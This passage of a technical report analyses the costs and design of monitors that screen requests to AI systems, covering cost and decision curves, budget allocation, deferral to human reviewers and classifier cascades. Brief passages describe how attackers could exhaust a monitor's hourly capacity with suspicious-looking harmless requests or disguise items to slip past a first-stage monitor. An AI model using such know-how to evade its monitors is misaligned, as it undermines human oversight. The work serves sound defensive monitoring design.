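An operator who isn't sure of the prices or the base rate can plot the result for a whole range of them. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, combine prices and base rate in a single number on the horizontal axis:

*x* = *b* × *M* / (*b* × *M* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *M* is the extra cost of missing a harmful item instead of catching it, and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. The vertical axis shows the cost of a monitor's errors as a fraction of what it would be if every verdict were wrong:

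*y* = *x* × (1 − recall) + (1 − *x*) × false positive rate

Each monitor at a fixed threshold is therefore a straight line. A's line runs from 0.02 on the left to 0.20 on the right, and B's from 0.005 to 0.10. The line for flagging nothing rises diagonally from 0 to 1, and the line for flagging everything falls from 1 to 0. A's line is below both diagonals when *x* is between 2.4% and 83%, and B's when it is between 0.55% and 91%. Outside its range, a monitor is worse than giving every item the same verdict. The lower limits match the base rates at which A and B become more accurate than flagging nothing, because *x* equals the base rate when both errors cost the same.

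Researchers can easily overlook these limits. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published comparison on sonar data that made one kind of error cost up to ten times as much as the other. The classifiers were useful only when *x* was between 0.28 and 0.75. The tests with cost ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 fell outside that range, so always giving the same answer would have cost less than using the classifiers.

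A standard cost curve always favours B, whose line is below A's everywhere, because the curve leaves out the cost of running the monitors. Drummond and Holte warn that nobody can read absolute costs off the curve, and an operator needs them to add the running cost. If an alarm costs 500 units and a miss costs 100,000, *x* is 0.166 and getting every verdict wrong would cost 599 units per item. Dividing each monitor's running cost by 599 and adding it to the curve raises A from 0.050 to 0.052 and B from 0.021 to 0.054. A is then slightly cheaper, as in the direct calculation.

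Medical researchers use a related plot, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They begin with the lowest risk of disease at which a patient would want treatment. If a doctor would do up to 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, that threshold is 10%, and a missed cancer is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The value of a test is then

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

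where *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold. For A and B, at the settings used throughout, the net benefit per million items is:

| Threshold | False alarms that cancel out one catch | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 700 | 875 |
| 1% | 99 | 598 | 850 |
| 5% | 19 | −252 | 637 |
| 10% | 9 | −1,420 | 345 |

A figure of 700 means that monitor A is worth as much as a monitor that catches 700 harmful items with no false alarms. Flagging nothing scores zero. Before running costs are subtracted, a monitor scores above zero when the threshold is below its precision, which is 3.8% for A and 15.3% for B.

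The plot is useful when an operator can give a range of thresholds but not an exact one, as may often happen. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, apply the method to 740 men whose doctors had recommended a biopsy for prostate cancer after a blood test. They judged that the risk of cancer at which most men would choose a biopsy lies between 10% and 40%. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better over that whole range than biopsying everyone or no one, so they didn't need an exact threshold. If the best option changes within the range, Flores and colleagues offer a score that averages the loss from errors over only the plausible thresholds.

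Decision curves normally leave out the cost of the test too, but Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg describe a correction. The analyst decides how many patients it would be worth testing to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracts one divided by that number from the net benefit. At the prices above, a catch saves 99,500 units, so a perfect monitor with B's running cost would be worth running on up to 4,975 items per catch. The correction therefore lowers B's net benefit by 201 per million items and A's by 10. At the 0.5% threshold, A's net benefit is then 690 per million and B's is 674.

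### Cost per harmful item caught

Some operators may prefer to divide the running cost by the number of harmful items caught, which gives 1,250 units per catch for A and 22,222 for B. Unlike cost per decision, this measure partly reflects recall, but it can make a very weak monitor look excellent. Suppose a simple word filter costs 0.01 units per item and catches 5% of the harmful ones. It costs 200 units per catch, less than a sixth of A's figure, but misses 950 of the 1,000 harmful items. Similarly, running A on a random half of the traffic catches half as many harmful items as running it on everything, but the cost per catch is the same.

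Cost per catch also depends heavily on the base rate. If harm were ten times rarer, A would still cost 1 unit per decision but 12,500 units per catch. Two companies using the same monitor could therefore publish very different costs per catch.

The operator should decide whether to upgrade by dividing the extra cost by the extra catches. Replacing the word filter with A costs 1,320 units for each additional catch. Replacing A with B costs 190,000, or 115,575 after subtracting the savings on alarms at 500 units each. B's average of 22,222 units per catch understates the cost of each extra catch because it includes the 800 items that A would have caught anyway.

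Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, explains the same mistake with a 1975 study of a cheap test for colon cancer, which doctors repeated up to six times. Among 10,000 people, 72 of whom had cancer, the first test found 66 cases at $1,175 each. All six tests cost an average of $2,441 per case found, but the sixth test alone cost $12,494 and found only 0.0003 additional cases on average, or about $47 million per additional case. This calculation assumes that each test's misses are independent of the others, and Brown and Burrows (1990), in *The sixth stool guaiac test*, dispute the $47 million figure. The American Cancer Society had recommended six tests and later reduced the number.

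### Can anyone put a price on a catastrophic miss?

All of these methods need a rough estimate of how much harm a miss does, which may be impossible to make for the worst harms. One missed request might produce an insult, while another might help someone build a weapon that kills thousands of people. The average harm per miss therefore depends almost entirely on a few extreme cases, and nobody knows how often they occur. Lee and colleagues report that trying to quantify every factor in computer security usually gives misleading results, and they recommend relative scales instead. In the *Cost Models* section of the same work, they compare computing costs separately from damage because the two have different units.

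Governments face this problem too. Sunstein (2024) describes a US safety rule on rear visibility in cars. Some of the victims were small children run over by their own parents, and the standard value of a life, then $9 million, may not include the parents' lifelong anguish. The department responsible went ahead with the rule partly because of benefits it could not quantify.

One reply is to report break-even prices and let the operator judge whether the real cost is higher or lower. With reviewers at 50 cents per alarm, B is cheaper than A however much a miss costs, and cheaper than flagging nothing if the average miss does more than about $5.50 of harm. Many operators could tell whether their average miss exceeds $5.50 without knowing whether it costs $50 or $50,000.

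Break-even prices are much less helpful for catastrophes because nobody knows the base rate they depend on. Suppose one item in a billion would lead to a catastrophe, B is 10 percentage points more likely than A to catch it, and alarms cost nothing to handle. Running B instead of A on a billion items costs $1.9 million more and prevents 0.1 catastrophes on average, so B is the better buy if a catastrophe costs more than $19 million. If the rate is one in 100 billion, the break-even price is $1.9 billion. This range can still inform an operator's decision, but both ends rest on assumed rates, not measured ones.

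It helps to price each type of harm separately. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent card payment and gains 2% when it approves a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent customer and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A monitor that reports the type of harm could likewise have a much lower threshold for weapons than for insults.

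The other reply is to fix a minimum recall and find the cheapest way to reach it, which health economists call cost-effectiveness analysis. If the minimum is 85%, A and D are too weak at their current thresholds, but sending a random half of the traffic to A and the rest to B would just reach it, at a running cost of 10.5 units per item. The total must also include the cost of alarms. Otherwise the cheapest option would be to flag everything, which has a recall of 100% and no running cost. At 500 units per alarm, the mix costs 17.2 units per item and B alone costs 22.9, but at 2,000 units per alarm B is cheaper.

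A minimum recall is easy to explain and to write into a policy, but it implies a price for each extra catch. If alarms cost 500 units each, an operator who buys B instead of A to meet a 90% minimum pays 115,575 units per extra catch. If harm became ten times rarer, the same rule would cost about 1.15 million units per extra catch, and the operator might never notice. Publishing this implied price beside the minimum would make the choice easier to question. The minimum also has to apply to the harm that matters, since 90% recall on ordinary harmful requests doesn't guarantee 90% on rare attacks by skilled people.

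For most harms, break-even prices are more useful than a minimum recall because they show what the operator is paying for. A minimum recall makes more sense for a category of harm so severe that every plausible price for a miss is above the break-even point. The exact price then doesn't affect the choice between monitors, and the main constraint is the operator's budget.

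## How should a fixed monitoring budget be spent?

An operator with a fixed budget usually can't run a reasoning monitor on everything, and so has to choose which items to check. Stated formally, the aim is to

maximise recall, subject to average cost per item ≤ *C* and false positive rate ≤ *α*

The operator sets the budget *C* and the false positive limit *α*, for example at 5 units and 1%. Sending a random share of the traffic to the better monitor would keep spending within *C*, but choosing well which items to send should catch more harm for the same money. The false positive limit is easier to handle, and statisticians worked out how in the 1930s.

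### Which items to flag

Suppose a monitor sorts items into four bands by score (the figures are invented):

| Score | Share of all harmful items | Share of all harmless items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |
| High | 25% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Medium | 35% | 5% | 7 |
| Low | 20% | 94.4% | 0.2 |

A band's likelihood ratio is its share of all harmful items divided by its share of all harmless ones. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), an operator gets the highest recall for a given false positive rate by flagging the items with the highest ratios first and stopping at that rate.

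With a limit of 1%, the operator flags the top two bands, which uses 0.6 percentage points and catches 45% of harmful items. The other 0.4 points are enough to flag a random 8% of the medium band, which brings recall to 47.8%. The medium band contains the most harmful items, but an operator who started there would reach the limit after a fifth of the band, with a recall of 7%.

No other order gives higher recall at the same false positive rate. Any other selection with that rate leaves out some items with a higher ratio and includes some with a lower one, so swapping them would raise recall without adding false positives.

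At a fixed base rate, an item's probability of being harmful rises with its likelihood ratio, so flagging every item that scores above a threshold follows the Neyman-Pearson lemma if the monitor's scores rank items correctly. The lemma assumes the ratios are known, but a real monitor has to estimate them from data. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) treats this harder case as a search through a given set of classifiers for the one that misses the fewest harmful items while keeping false alarms within the limit.

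### A price for false alarms and a price for tokens

In the example, raising the limit on false positives from 1% to 1.1% would raise recall by 0.7 points, because the likelihood ratio in the medium band is 7. This exchange rate is a Lagrange multiplier, which gives the value of one more unit of a limited resource. Economists call it a shadow price, and Cosma Shalizi's *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) explains the lemma in these terms. Flagging another group of items is worthwhile if the added recall is greater than the added false positive rate times the shadow price, or equivalently, if the group's likelihood ratio is above the shadow price.

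The limit on spending has a price too. Let *λ* be the number of extra catches that one more token would buy on average. The operator should then check an item if

expected gain / tokens > *λ*

where the gain is the increase in the chance of catching harm. If *λ* is too low, the operator will overspend and has to raise it. If *λ* is too high, there will be money left over.

Everett showed in 1963 that this method also works for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to check an item. His *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls it "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, restate his main theorem that the selection made at a given price catches at least as much as any other selection with the same total cost. If another selection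 caught more for the same cost, it would have been the better choice at that price. They add that in many practical problems no price uses up the budget exactly, though some price may come close.

A price suits live traffic because the operator can decide about each item as it arrives, without comparing it with all the others. In the previous section, the operator had to set the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Here the budget and the limit on false positives determine the prices, and the operator can check whether they look reasonable. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua et al., 2025) used the Neyman-Pearson lemma to combine monitors under an average budget and more than doubled recall compared with a naive baseline.

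### Ranking items by gain per token

Suppose an operator has 1,000 tokens left and four items to choose from:

| Item | Gain in the chance of catching harm | Tokens | Gain per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 300 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 400 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 200 | 0.010 |

The gain from checking item 1 could be 0.010 because the item has a 2% chance of being harmful and the check would catch half of such harmful items. Checking an item that a cheaper monitor has already flagged adds nothing to recall, however suspicious the item looks, but it might remove a false alarm.

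Ranking by gain puts item 1 first, which uses up the budget for a gain of 0.010. Ranking by gain per token puts item 2 first and item 3 second. Items 1 and 4 tie for third place, but only item 4 fits into the remaining 300 tokens. Items 2, 3 and 4 together give a gain of 0.013 for 900 tokens, which is 30% more gain than item 1 gives, with 10% fewer tokens.

This is a small case of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of objects that fits in a bag of limited size. If the objects could be divided, choosing them in order of value per unit of size would always give the best result. Here that would mean spending the last 300 tokens on three-tenths of item 1, for a total of 0.014. No selection of whole items can exceed that total, and trying the other combinations shows that the best they can reach is 0.013.

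Ranking by gain per token can fail badly when one item is nearly as large as the budget. Suppose one item offers a gain of 0.003 for 100 tokens, another offers 0.020 for 1,000, and the budget is too small for both. Ranking selects the first because it has the higher gain per token, so the operator gets 0.003 instead of 0.020. Taking the better of the ranked selection and the best single item always secures at least half of the best possible gain. With thousands of items, the problem almost disappears, because the loss is never more than the gain from the first item that doesn't fit.

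The ranking also assumes that the gain from checking one request doesn't depend on which others are checked. If an attacker sends fifty copies of the same request, checking one is enough to judge them all, so checking all fifty would waste most of the money.

### When the operator can't know the cost in advance

A direct monitor's cost per decision is nearly fixed. Na's monitor reads at most 512 tokens in a single pass, and CoLaGuard, built by Sai and colleagues, runs a fixed number of hidden steps. With a reasoning monitor, the operator learns how many tokens an item takes only after the monitor has used them.

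Operations researchers call this the stochastic knapsack problem. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) gives an example with three items of equal value, restated here for a budget of 1,000 tokens. The first item takes 200 or 600 tokens with equal probability, the second always takes 800, and the third takes 400 or 900 with equal probability. Checking them in the best fixed order completes 1.5 items on average. An operator can complete 1.75 on average by checking the first item, then choosing the second if the first took 200 tokens or the third if it took 600.

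Dean and colleagues prove that a good fixed order always achieves at least a quarter of what the best flexible policy does. In some cases, flexibility helps by a factor of at least 1.37, according to *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026). That paper mostly studies a harsher version of the problem, in which exceeding the budget forfeits everything and the worst-case factor is between 2 and 8.47. A monitor that runs out of tokens normally loses only the verdict it was working on, so the milder version fits monitoring better. Both sets of bounds are for worst cases, in which a single item can fill much of the budget. For an operator who checks thousands of items and limits the length of each, ranking by gain per expected token should come close to the best policy.

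That ranking requires predicting the length. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains small predictors to estimate, from a model's internal states before it starts writing, how many tokens it will need to reach a correct answer. A greedy algorithm then divides a fixed total of tokens among the questions in a batch according to the expected gain in accuracy.

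Output length varies between runs on the same prompt, as described earlier, which limits how accurately it can be predicted. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each. On average, the 90th percentile of length was 4.6 times the median and the 99th percentile was 10.8 times the median. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) also found high variation with two models on chat, coding and reasoning tasks, though it sampled only three prompts from each dataset. A predictor trained on one run per prompt therefore learns partly from noise, as *Robust Length Prediction* argues. To budget for average cost, the operator needs the mean length for each kind of item, which is easier to estimate than the length of a particular run.

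A monitor can also learn to choose when to reason. Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained their monitor with a reward that discourages reasoning on examples a stronger model finds easy. When they removed this reward, the monitor was reasoning on nearly 100% of examples within about 60 training steps and never went back to reasoning selectively.

#### Stopping early

The theory changes a great deal if the operator can abandon an item partway. Imagine 100 items, each with an even chance of needing almost no tokens or more than the whole budget. An operator who has to finish every item completes one on average before a long item uses up the budget, while an operator who can stop partway completes about 50. Dean and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they leave cancellation out of their analysis, and *Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization via Poisson Approximation* (2012) studies the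 version that allows it.

The effect is also large for the monitor in the earlier example, which writes 10,000 tokens on 1% of items and at most 500 on the rest. With a limit of 500 tokens, it finishes 99% of items and uses an average of 140 tokens per item. Each unfinished item would need another 9,500 tokens, so starting new items produces about 67 times as many verdicts per token. The unfinished items may well be harder and more suspicious, but while other items remain unchecked, verdicts on the unfinished ones would have to be about 67 times as valuable to justify the extra tokens.

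Several methods try to make a model finish within a limit instead of cutting it off. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts special tokens as the model writes and trains the model to use them to control the length of its output. On competition mathematics, its accuracy was on average 4.9% higher than that of the comparison methods across all the budgets tested. In *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025), a small second model estimates after each token how much reasoning remains, and the method uses this estimate to steer the output towards the budget.

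*BOSS* (2026) guarantees that each item stays within its budget, even when the model is called several times. Before each call, it checks that the prompt and the longest permitted output would together fit in the remaining budget. It then chooses between returning the current answer, generating another one and comparing the answers it has. The guarantee requires reserving tokens that most calls won't use. With a limit of 1,000 tokens per item, the example monitor would need to reserve 10,000 tokens to check ten items at once, but would write an average of only 1,450 tokens across all ten.

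These experiments used mathematics and other questions with definite answers, so it is unclear how much accuracy a safety monitor would lose under the same limits.

### Average budgets and hourly limits

A monthly budget limits average spending, so cheaper hours can offset an expensive one. With a fixed number of GPUs, there is a hard limit on how much monitoring can run at any moment, because idle capacity can't be saved for later.

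Suppose 2,000 items an hour look suspicious enough to send to the reasoning monitor in the example, which writes an average of 235 tokens per item without a limit. An ordinary hour then takes an average of 470,000 tokens, and a 30-day month takes about 338 million. The hourly total has a standard deviation of about 44,000 tokens, because a few very long items can change it substantially. An operator with a hard hourly limit would need a capacity of about 557,000 tokens, 18% above the average, to cover 97.5% of ordinary hours. Limiting the monitor to 1,000 tokens per item would reduce both the average and the variation, and shrink that margin to about 4%.

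Suppose an attacker sends 8,000 extra suspicious items in one hour, bringing that hour's total to 10,000. Under the monthly budget, the operator can check all the extra items for 1.9 million tokens, less than 0.6% of the month's total, and make up for it later by raising *λ* slightly. Under the hourly limit of 557,000 tokens, the monitor can check only about 2,400 of the 10,000.

The operator can soften this by raising *λ* during the burst, so that the checks go to the items with the highest gain per token. Checking items in order of arrival would be much worse, because an attacker could use up the hour's capacity with thousands of harmless requests that look suspicious, then send the harmful one. As with unfinished verdicts, the operator has to decide in advance whether to block the unchecked items or let them through. The operator could also hold them until there is capacity, but that delays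 everyone.

A budget averaged over a month can still run out if an attack continues. At 10,000 suspicious items an hour, the month's tokens would last six days. A sensible arrangement might combine a monthly budget with a daily limit set well above normal use, so that a short burst gets full checks and a person has to decide how to respond to a long one.

### When reviewers are the bottleneck

Reviewers' time is usually a hard limit too, because an operator can rent computing power much faster than it can hire and train people. This limit can change which monitor is better. In the running example, 800 of monitor A's 20,780 alarms are true, as are 900 of monitor B's 5,895. If reviewers can handle only 5,000 alarms and pick them at random, they will find about 192 harmful items with A and 763 with B. A's recall is only 10 points lower, but most of the harmful items it flags would go unreviewed.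 Reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first would help both monitors.

Research on which cases to leave to people is called "learning to defer". *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) lets a classifier leave some items undecided and sets separate limits on its two error rates among the items it does decide. Separate limits matter because, when harm is rare, a classifier that flags nothing would easily meet a single limit on all errors, just as it would score well on accuracy.

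Much of the earlier work assigned each case to whoever was most likely to get it right, regardless of whether that person had time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) pointed out that if one fraud analyst is better than all the others, this approach sends that analyst every case. When capacity is limited, the best analyst should get the cases that the others are most likely to get wrong.

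Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that does this. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch of cases together so that nobody exceeds their capacity. The batches matter because a team that can review 3,000 cases a month can't review 1,000 of them in one day. They tested it on synthetic applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated analysts and a classifier sharing the alerts from a first screening model. To price the errors, they converted a 5% limit on false positives into the cost ratio it implies, which made one missed fraud as bad as about 17.5 false alarms. With the screening model set to the same 5% rate, the costs were:

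| Who decides | Cost per 100 alerts, in missed frauds |
|---|---|
| Reject every application with an alert | 4.79 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Best analyst with time left, case by case | 3.63 |
| Whole batch assigned together | 3.4 |

Most of the improvement over the classifier comes from using analysts and matching them to cases. Planning the batch as a whole adds another 6%. In one of the six scenarios, the system did no better than random assignment. Real analysts may be less predictable than simulated ones.

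Later work also modeled the queue for review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models a platform where both the number of posts and the capacity for review change over time, so a post sent to reviewers may have to wait and delays the posts behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for when a language model should pass a question to experts, which is when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting.

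The threshold therefore depends on the length of the queue. In the main experiment, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a review 0.25, and each waiting question 0.03 per round. If experts always finished before the next question arrived, the model should send them every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. But experts finish a review in only 35% of rounds, which lowers the threshold to at most 69%, and it falls further as the queue grows. Algorithms that took the queue into account generally beat those that ignored it by a wide margin when experts were slow, but had no advantage when experts were immediately available. The tests used mathematics and medical questions and assumed that experts are always right. Still, an operator during a burst faces the same trade-off and should send reviewers only the more doubtful items.

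Saketos and colleagues also address a problem with any system that learns from its reviewers: it gets feedback only on the cases it sends them. If a few lucky results push its accuracy estimate too high for some type of case, it stops sending that type, and the estimate is never corrected. Their algorithm avoids this by using an estimate near the low end of what the evidence allows, so it keeps sending uncertain types until it has enough results. Trusting the model's own confidence can lead to much larger losses. On the medical questions, even answers that the larger model gave in all 20 attempts were right only 79% of the time. Measured against the ideal policy, a rule that took such scores at face value lost 20 to 65 times as much as their best algorithm.

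An operator can reserve some review time for items that the monitor did not flag. When harm is rare, a purely random sample of these items would find very few misses. Monitor A does not flag 979,220 items, of which only 200 are harmful, so a random sample of 250 would contain 0.05 harmful items on average. Drawing most of the sample from items just below the threshold would find more of the misses, but the operator would need to record how likely each item was to be picked and correct for it when estimating recall.

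## How does a cascade of cheap and expensive classifiers work?

A cascade is a chain of classifiers in which a cheap one sees every item and passes only some on to a more expensive one. The cheap monitor's score helps the operator decide which items deserve an expensive check. In the simplest version, the first stage scores every item, and items below a threshold pass as harmless. The second stage judges the rest, and its verdict is final. The average cost is

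cost per decision = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost per escalated item

where the escalation rate is the share of items that the first stage passes on.

### Monitor A followed by monitor B

An operator who uses A as a first stage should lower its threshold. B can still clear a harmless item that A escalates, but nothing can recover a harmful item that A lets through. Suppose that at a looser threshold A has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%. On its own, A would then raise almost 100,000 false alarms. As a first stage, it escalates 950 harmful and 99,900 harmless items, which is 10.1% of the traffic, so the cost is

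1 + 0.101 × 20 = 3.0 units

If the two monitors err independently, B catches 90% of the 950 harmful items and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 99,900 harmless ones.

| | A alone, usual threshold | B alone | A then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per item | 1 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Recall | 80% | 90% | 85.5% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 4,995 | 500 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 15.3% | 63% |

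The cascade catches 45 fewer harmful items than B alone, but it raises one-tenth as many false alarms and costs less than one-sixth as much. A random mix of A and B that costs 3 units would have a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 1.84%, so choosing which items to send to B makes a large difference.

The escalation rate has to be measured on realistic traffic. On a test set that is half harmful, A would escalate 52.5% of items and the cascade would seem to cost 11.5 units. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of their cascades from harmless items only, assuming that harmful ones are a negligible share of real use.

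### When both monitors find the same items hard

A and B probably won't make independent errors, because some items are hard for any monitor. At these settings, A misses 50 harmful items and B would miss 100. If B would also miss all 50 of the items A misses, the cascade catches 900, as many as B alone. If B would have caught all 50, the cascade catches 850. Recall can therefore range from 85% to 90%, and would be near the bottom of that range if the errors were independent.

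Shared mistakes have the opposite effect on false alarms. If A escalates every harmless item that B would wrongly flag, the cascade produces all 4,995 of B's false alarms instead of 500. B's false positive rate on the escalated items is then 5%, ten times its usual rate. If A escalates every item that B would flag, harmful or harmless, the cascade gives the same verdicts as B for 3 units instead of 20.

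The worst combination is a recall of 85% with a false positive rate of 0.5%. At the earlier prices of 500 units per alarm and 100,000 per miss, the cascade's total cost is still only 20.9 units per item, compared with 31.4 for A and 32.9 for B. B alone would cost less than the cascade only if a miss cost more than about 340,000 units.

Overlap can also increase the cost of running B. If B uses twice as much reasoning as usual on the items that A flags as suspicious, B costs 40 units on each of them and the cascade costs 5.0 units per item.

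The cascade could cost even more if its second-stage monitor writes a few very long outputs. The example monitor from the section on cost writes 100 tokens on 90% of items, 500 on 9% and 10,000 on 1%. If the first stage escalated exactly the longest tenth, those items would use 62% of all the tokens the monitor would write on the full traffic. With B's average cost of 20 units, the cascade would cost 13.3 units instead of 3. An operator should therefore measure the second stage's cost, recall and false positive rate on items that the first stage has escalated.

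### Two thresholds

In the simple cascade, A can clear an item but can't flag one. Kramár and colleagues give the first stage a second, higher threshold. It passes items below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends those in between to the expensive model. Setting the two thresholds equally far from the monitor's usual one is simple but suboptimal, according to Kramár and colleagues.

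Suppose A has an upper threshold, with 40% of harmful items and 0.05% of harmless ones scoring above it, and B's error rates don't depend on A's score. The cascade then flags 400 harmful items immediately, and B catches 495 of the 550 that A escalates. Recall rises from 85.5% to 89.5%, but false alarms also rise, from about 500 to about 1,000, because B no longer checks the harmless items above the upper threshold.

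The upper threshold saves almost no money here. Only about 900 of 1,000,000 items exceed it, so the escalation rate falls from 10.1% to 10.0%. When harm is rare, the main reason for an upper threshold is to keep B from clearing the items that A scores as most suspicious.

The operator can also combine the two scores, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. For example, if A gives an item 0.9 and B gives it 0.4, B alone would pass it at a threshold of 0.5, but an operator using the average, 0.65, would flag it. Averaging adds no monitoring cost because both monitors have already scored the item. A plain average weights the weaker monitor as heavily as the stronger one, so the operator may get better results by choosing the weights with labelled items that A has escalated.

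### The reject option

The standard rule for when a classifier should decline to answer is Chow's, from 1970. The classifier should decline when its chance of being wrong is greater than the penalty for declining, measured as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes this rule as the special case of a cascade whose second stage is always right.

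The same reasoning gives both thresholds when misses and false alarms have different costs. Let *p* be the probability, according to A, that an item is harmful. With an alarm at 500 units, a miss at 100,000 and B's verdict at 20, the expected costs are

pass: 100,000 × *p*

flag: 500

escalate to a perfect second stage: 20 + 500 × *p*

escalate to B: 22.5 + 10,447.5 × *p*

The last line includes B's mistakes, again assuming that B's error rates don't depend on A's score. Escalating is cheapest when *p* is between 0.02% and 96% if the second stage is perfect, but only between 0.025% and 4.6% if the second stage is B.

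The upper limit falls so far because B misses 10% of harmful items and each miss is very expensive. If A's score gives a 10% chance of harm, B would probably clear the item correctly, but flagging it without running B has a lower expected cost. At these prices, Chow's rule would send far too many suspicious items to B. The calculation requires A's scores to be accurate probabilities on real traffic, which they often aren't.

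### How a cascade can beat its strongest member

Cunningham and colleagues often found that a cascade did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even though the added first stage was weaker and the scores weren't combined. They think this is because the two classifiers make different mistakes, so a lenient first stage removes many more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct catches.

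Suppose A's threshold is so low that it escalates 99.5% of harmful items and half of the harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the cascade catches 89.6% of harmful items, almost as many as B alone, and its false positive rate is 0.25% instead of 0.5%. The operator can then lower B's threshold. If this gives B alone a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 1%, the cascade has a recall of 91.5% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The cascade then catches more harmful items than B alone did at the old threshold, with the same false positive rate, and costs 11 units instead of 20.

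The gain disappears if A escalates every harmless item that B would wrongly flag. It may also disappear when people attack the system, because items that an attacker has learned to disguise as harmless to A never reach B. If A's threshold is too high, the cascade can do worse than A alone. For example, if A escalates only half of the harmful items, the cascade's recall can't exceed 50%, however good B is.

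### Faces in photographs

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes the best-known early cascade, a face detector built to run on ordinary computers. The detector moves a small window across an image at many positions and sizes, and decides whether each window contains a face. The test set of 130 images had about 75 million windows and 507 faces, a base rate of roughly one face per 148,000 windows.

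The detector measures simple features, such as whether the band across the eyes is darker than the cheeks below it. Its 38 stages contain 6,061 features in total, and any stage can permanently reject a window. Because the first two stages reject most windows, the detector evaluates an average of only 10 features per window. It was about 15 times faster than a leading earlier detector.

Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, give a formula for the average work in a cascade of any length. If *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on are the numbers of features in each stage, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of windows that each stage passes on, then

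average features per window = *n*₁ + *p*₁ × *n*₂ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *n*₃ + …

In the 2004 version, the first stage uses 2 features and rejects about half of the non-faces, and the second uses 10 and rejects 80%. If that 80% refers to the windows that reach the second stage, about a tenth of windows reach the third, which uses 25 features. The first three stages then use an average of about 2 + 5 + 2.5 = 9.5 features per window.

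The error rates multiply in the same way. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces have

detection rate: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

false positive rate: 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006%

Each stage has to keep almost every face, but it doesn't have to be very good at rejecting non-faces. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones point out that learning algorithms usually minimise the total number of errors instead. In the face detector, Viola and Jones lower each stage's threshold after training until the stage keeps enough faces.

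This multiplication doesn't assume independent errors, because Viola and Jones measure each stage's rates only on the windows that reach it. The figures for A and B needed that assumption because B's rates were measured on all traffic. At the same detection rate, the later stages of the face detector have higher false positive rates, because the earlier stages have already removed the easy non-faces.

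Viola and Jones run the early stages on hundreds of millions of image windows without faces, then use the windows those stages wrongly accept as training examples for the next stage. In a small experiment, a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers was about as accurate as one 200-feature classifier and nearly ten times faster.

They also tested a majority vote of three similarly trained detectors. With 10 false detections in the whole test set, the vote found 81.1% of faces, compared with 76.1% for the single detector. With 167 false detections, the vote did slightly worse, finding 93.7% compared with 93.9%. They attribute the modest gain to correlated errors. For the same reason, a cascade of two monitors trained on the same data may improve on a single monitor less than an operator expects.

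### Training the stages together

Viola and Jones chose the number of stages and the size of each partly by trial and error, because finding the best combination is extremely difficult. Later researchers made the amount of computation part of the training. For example, *Boosting Classifier Cascades* (Vasconcelos and Saberian, 2010) describes an algorithm that chooses the number of stages and the classifiers in them by minimising a sum of errors and computation.

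*Designing Efficient Cascaded Classifiers* (Raykar, Krishnapuram and Yu, 2010) describes a way to train all the stages at once. During training, each stage passes an item on with a certain probability instead of making a yes-or-no decision. This makes it possible to calculate the expected cost of the whole cascade, so training can maximise a measure of accuracy minus that cost multiplied by a weight β. A higher β gives a cheaper cascade. Since any one stage can reject an item, the stages can also learn to remove different kinds of false positive.

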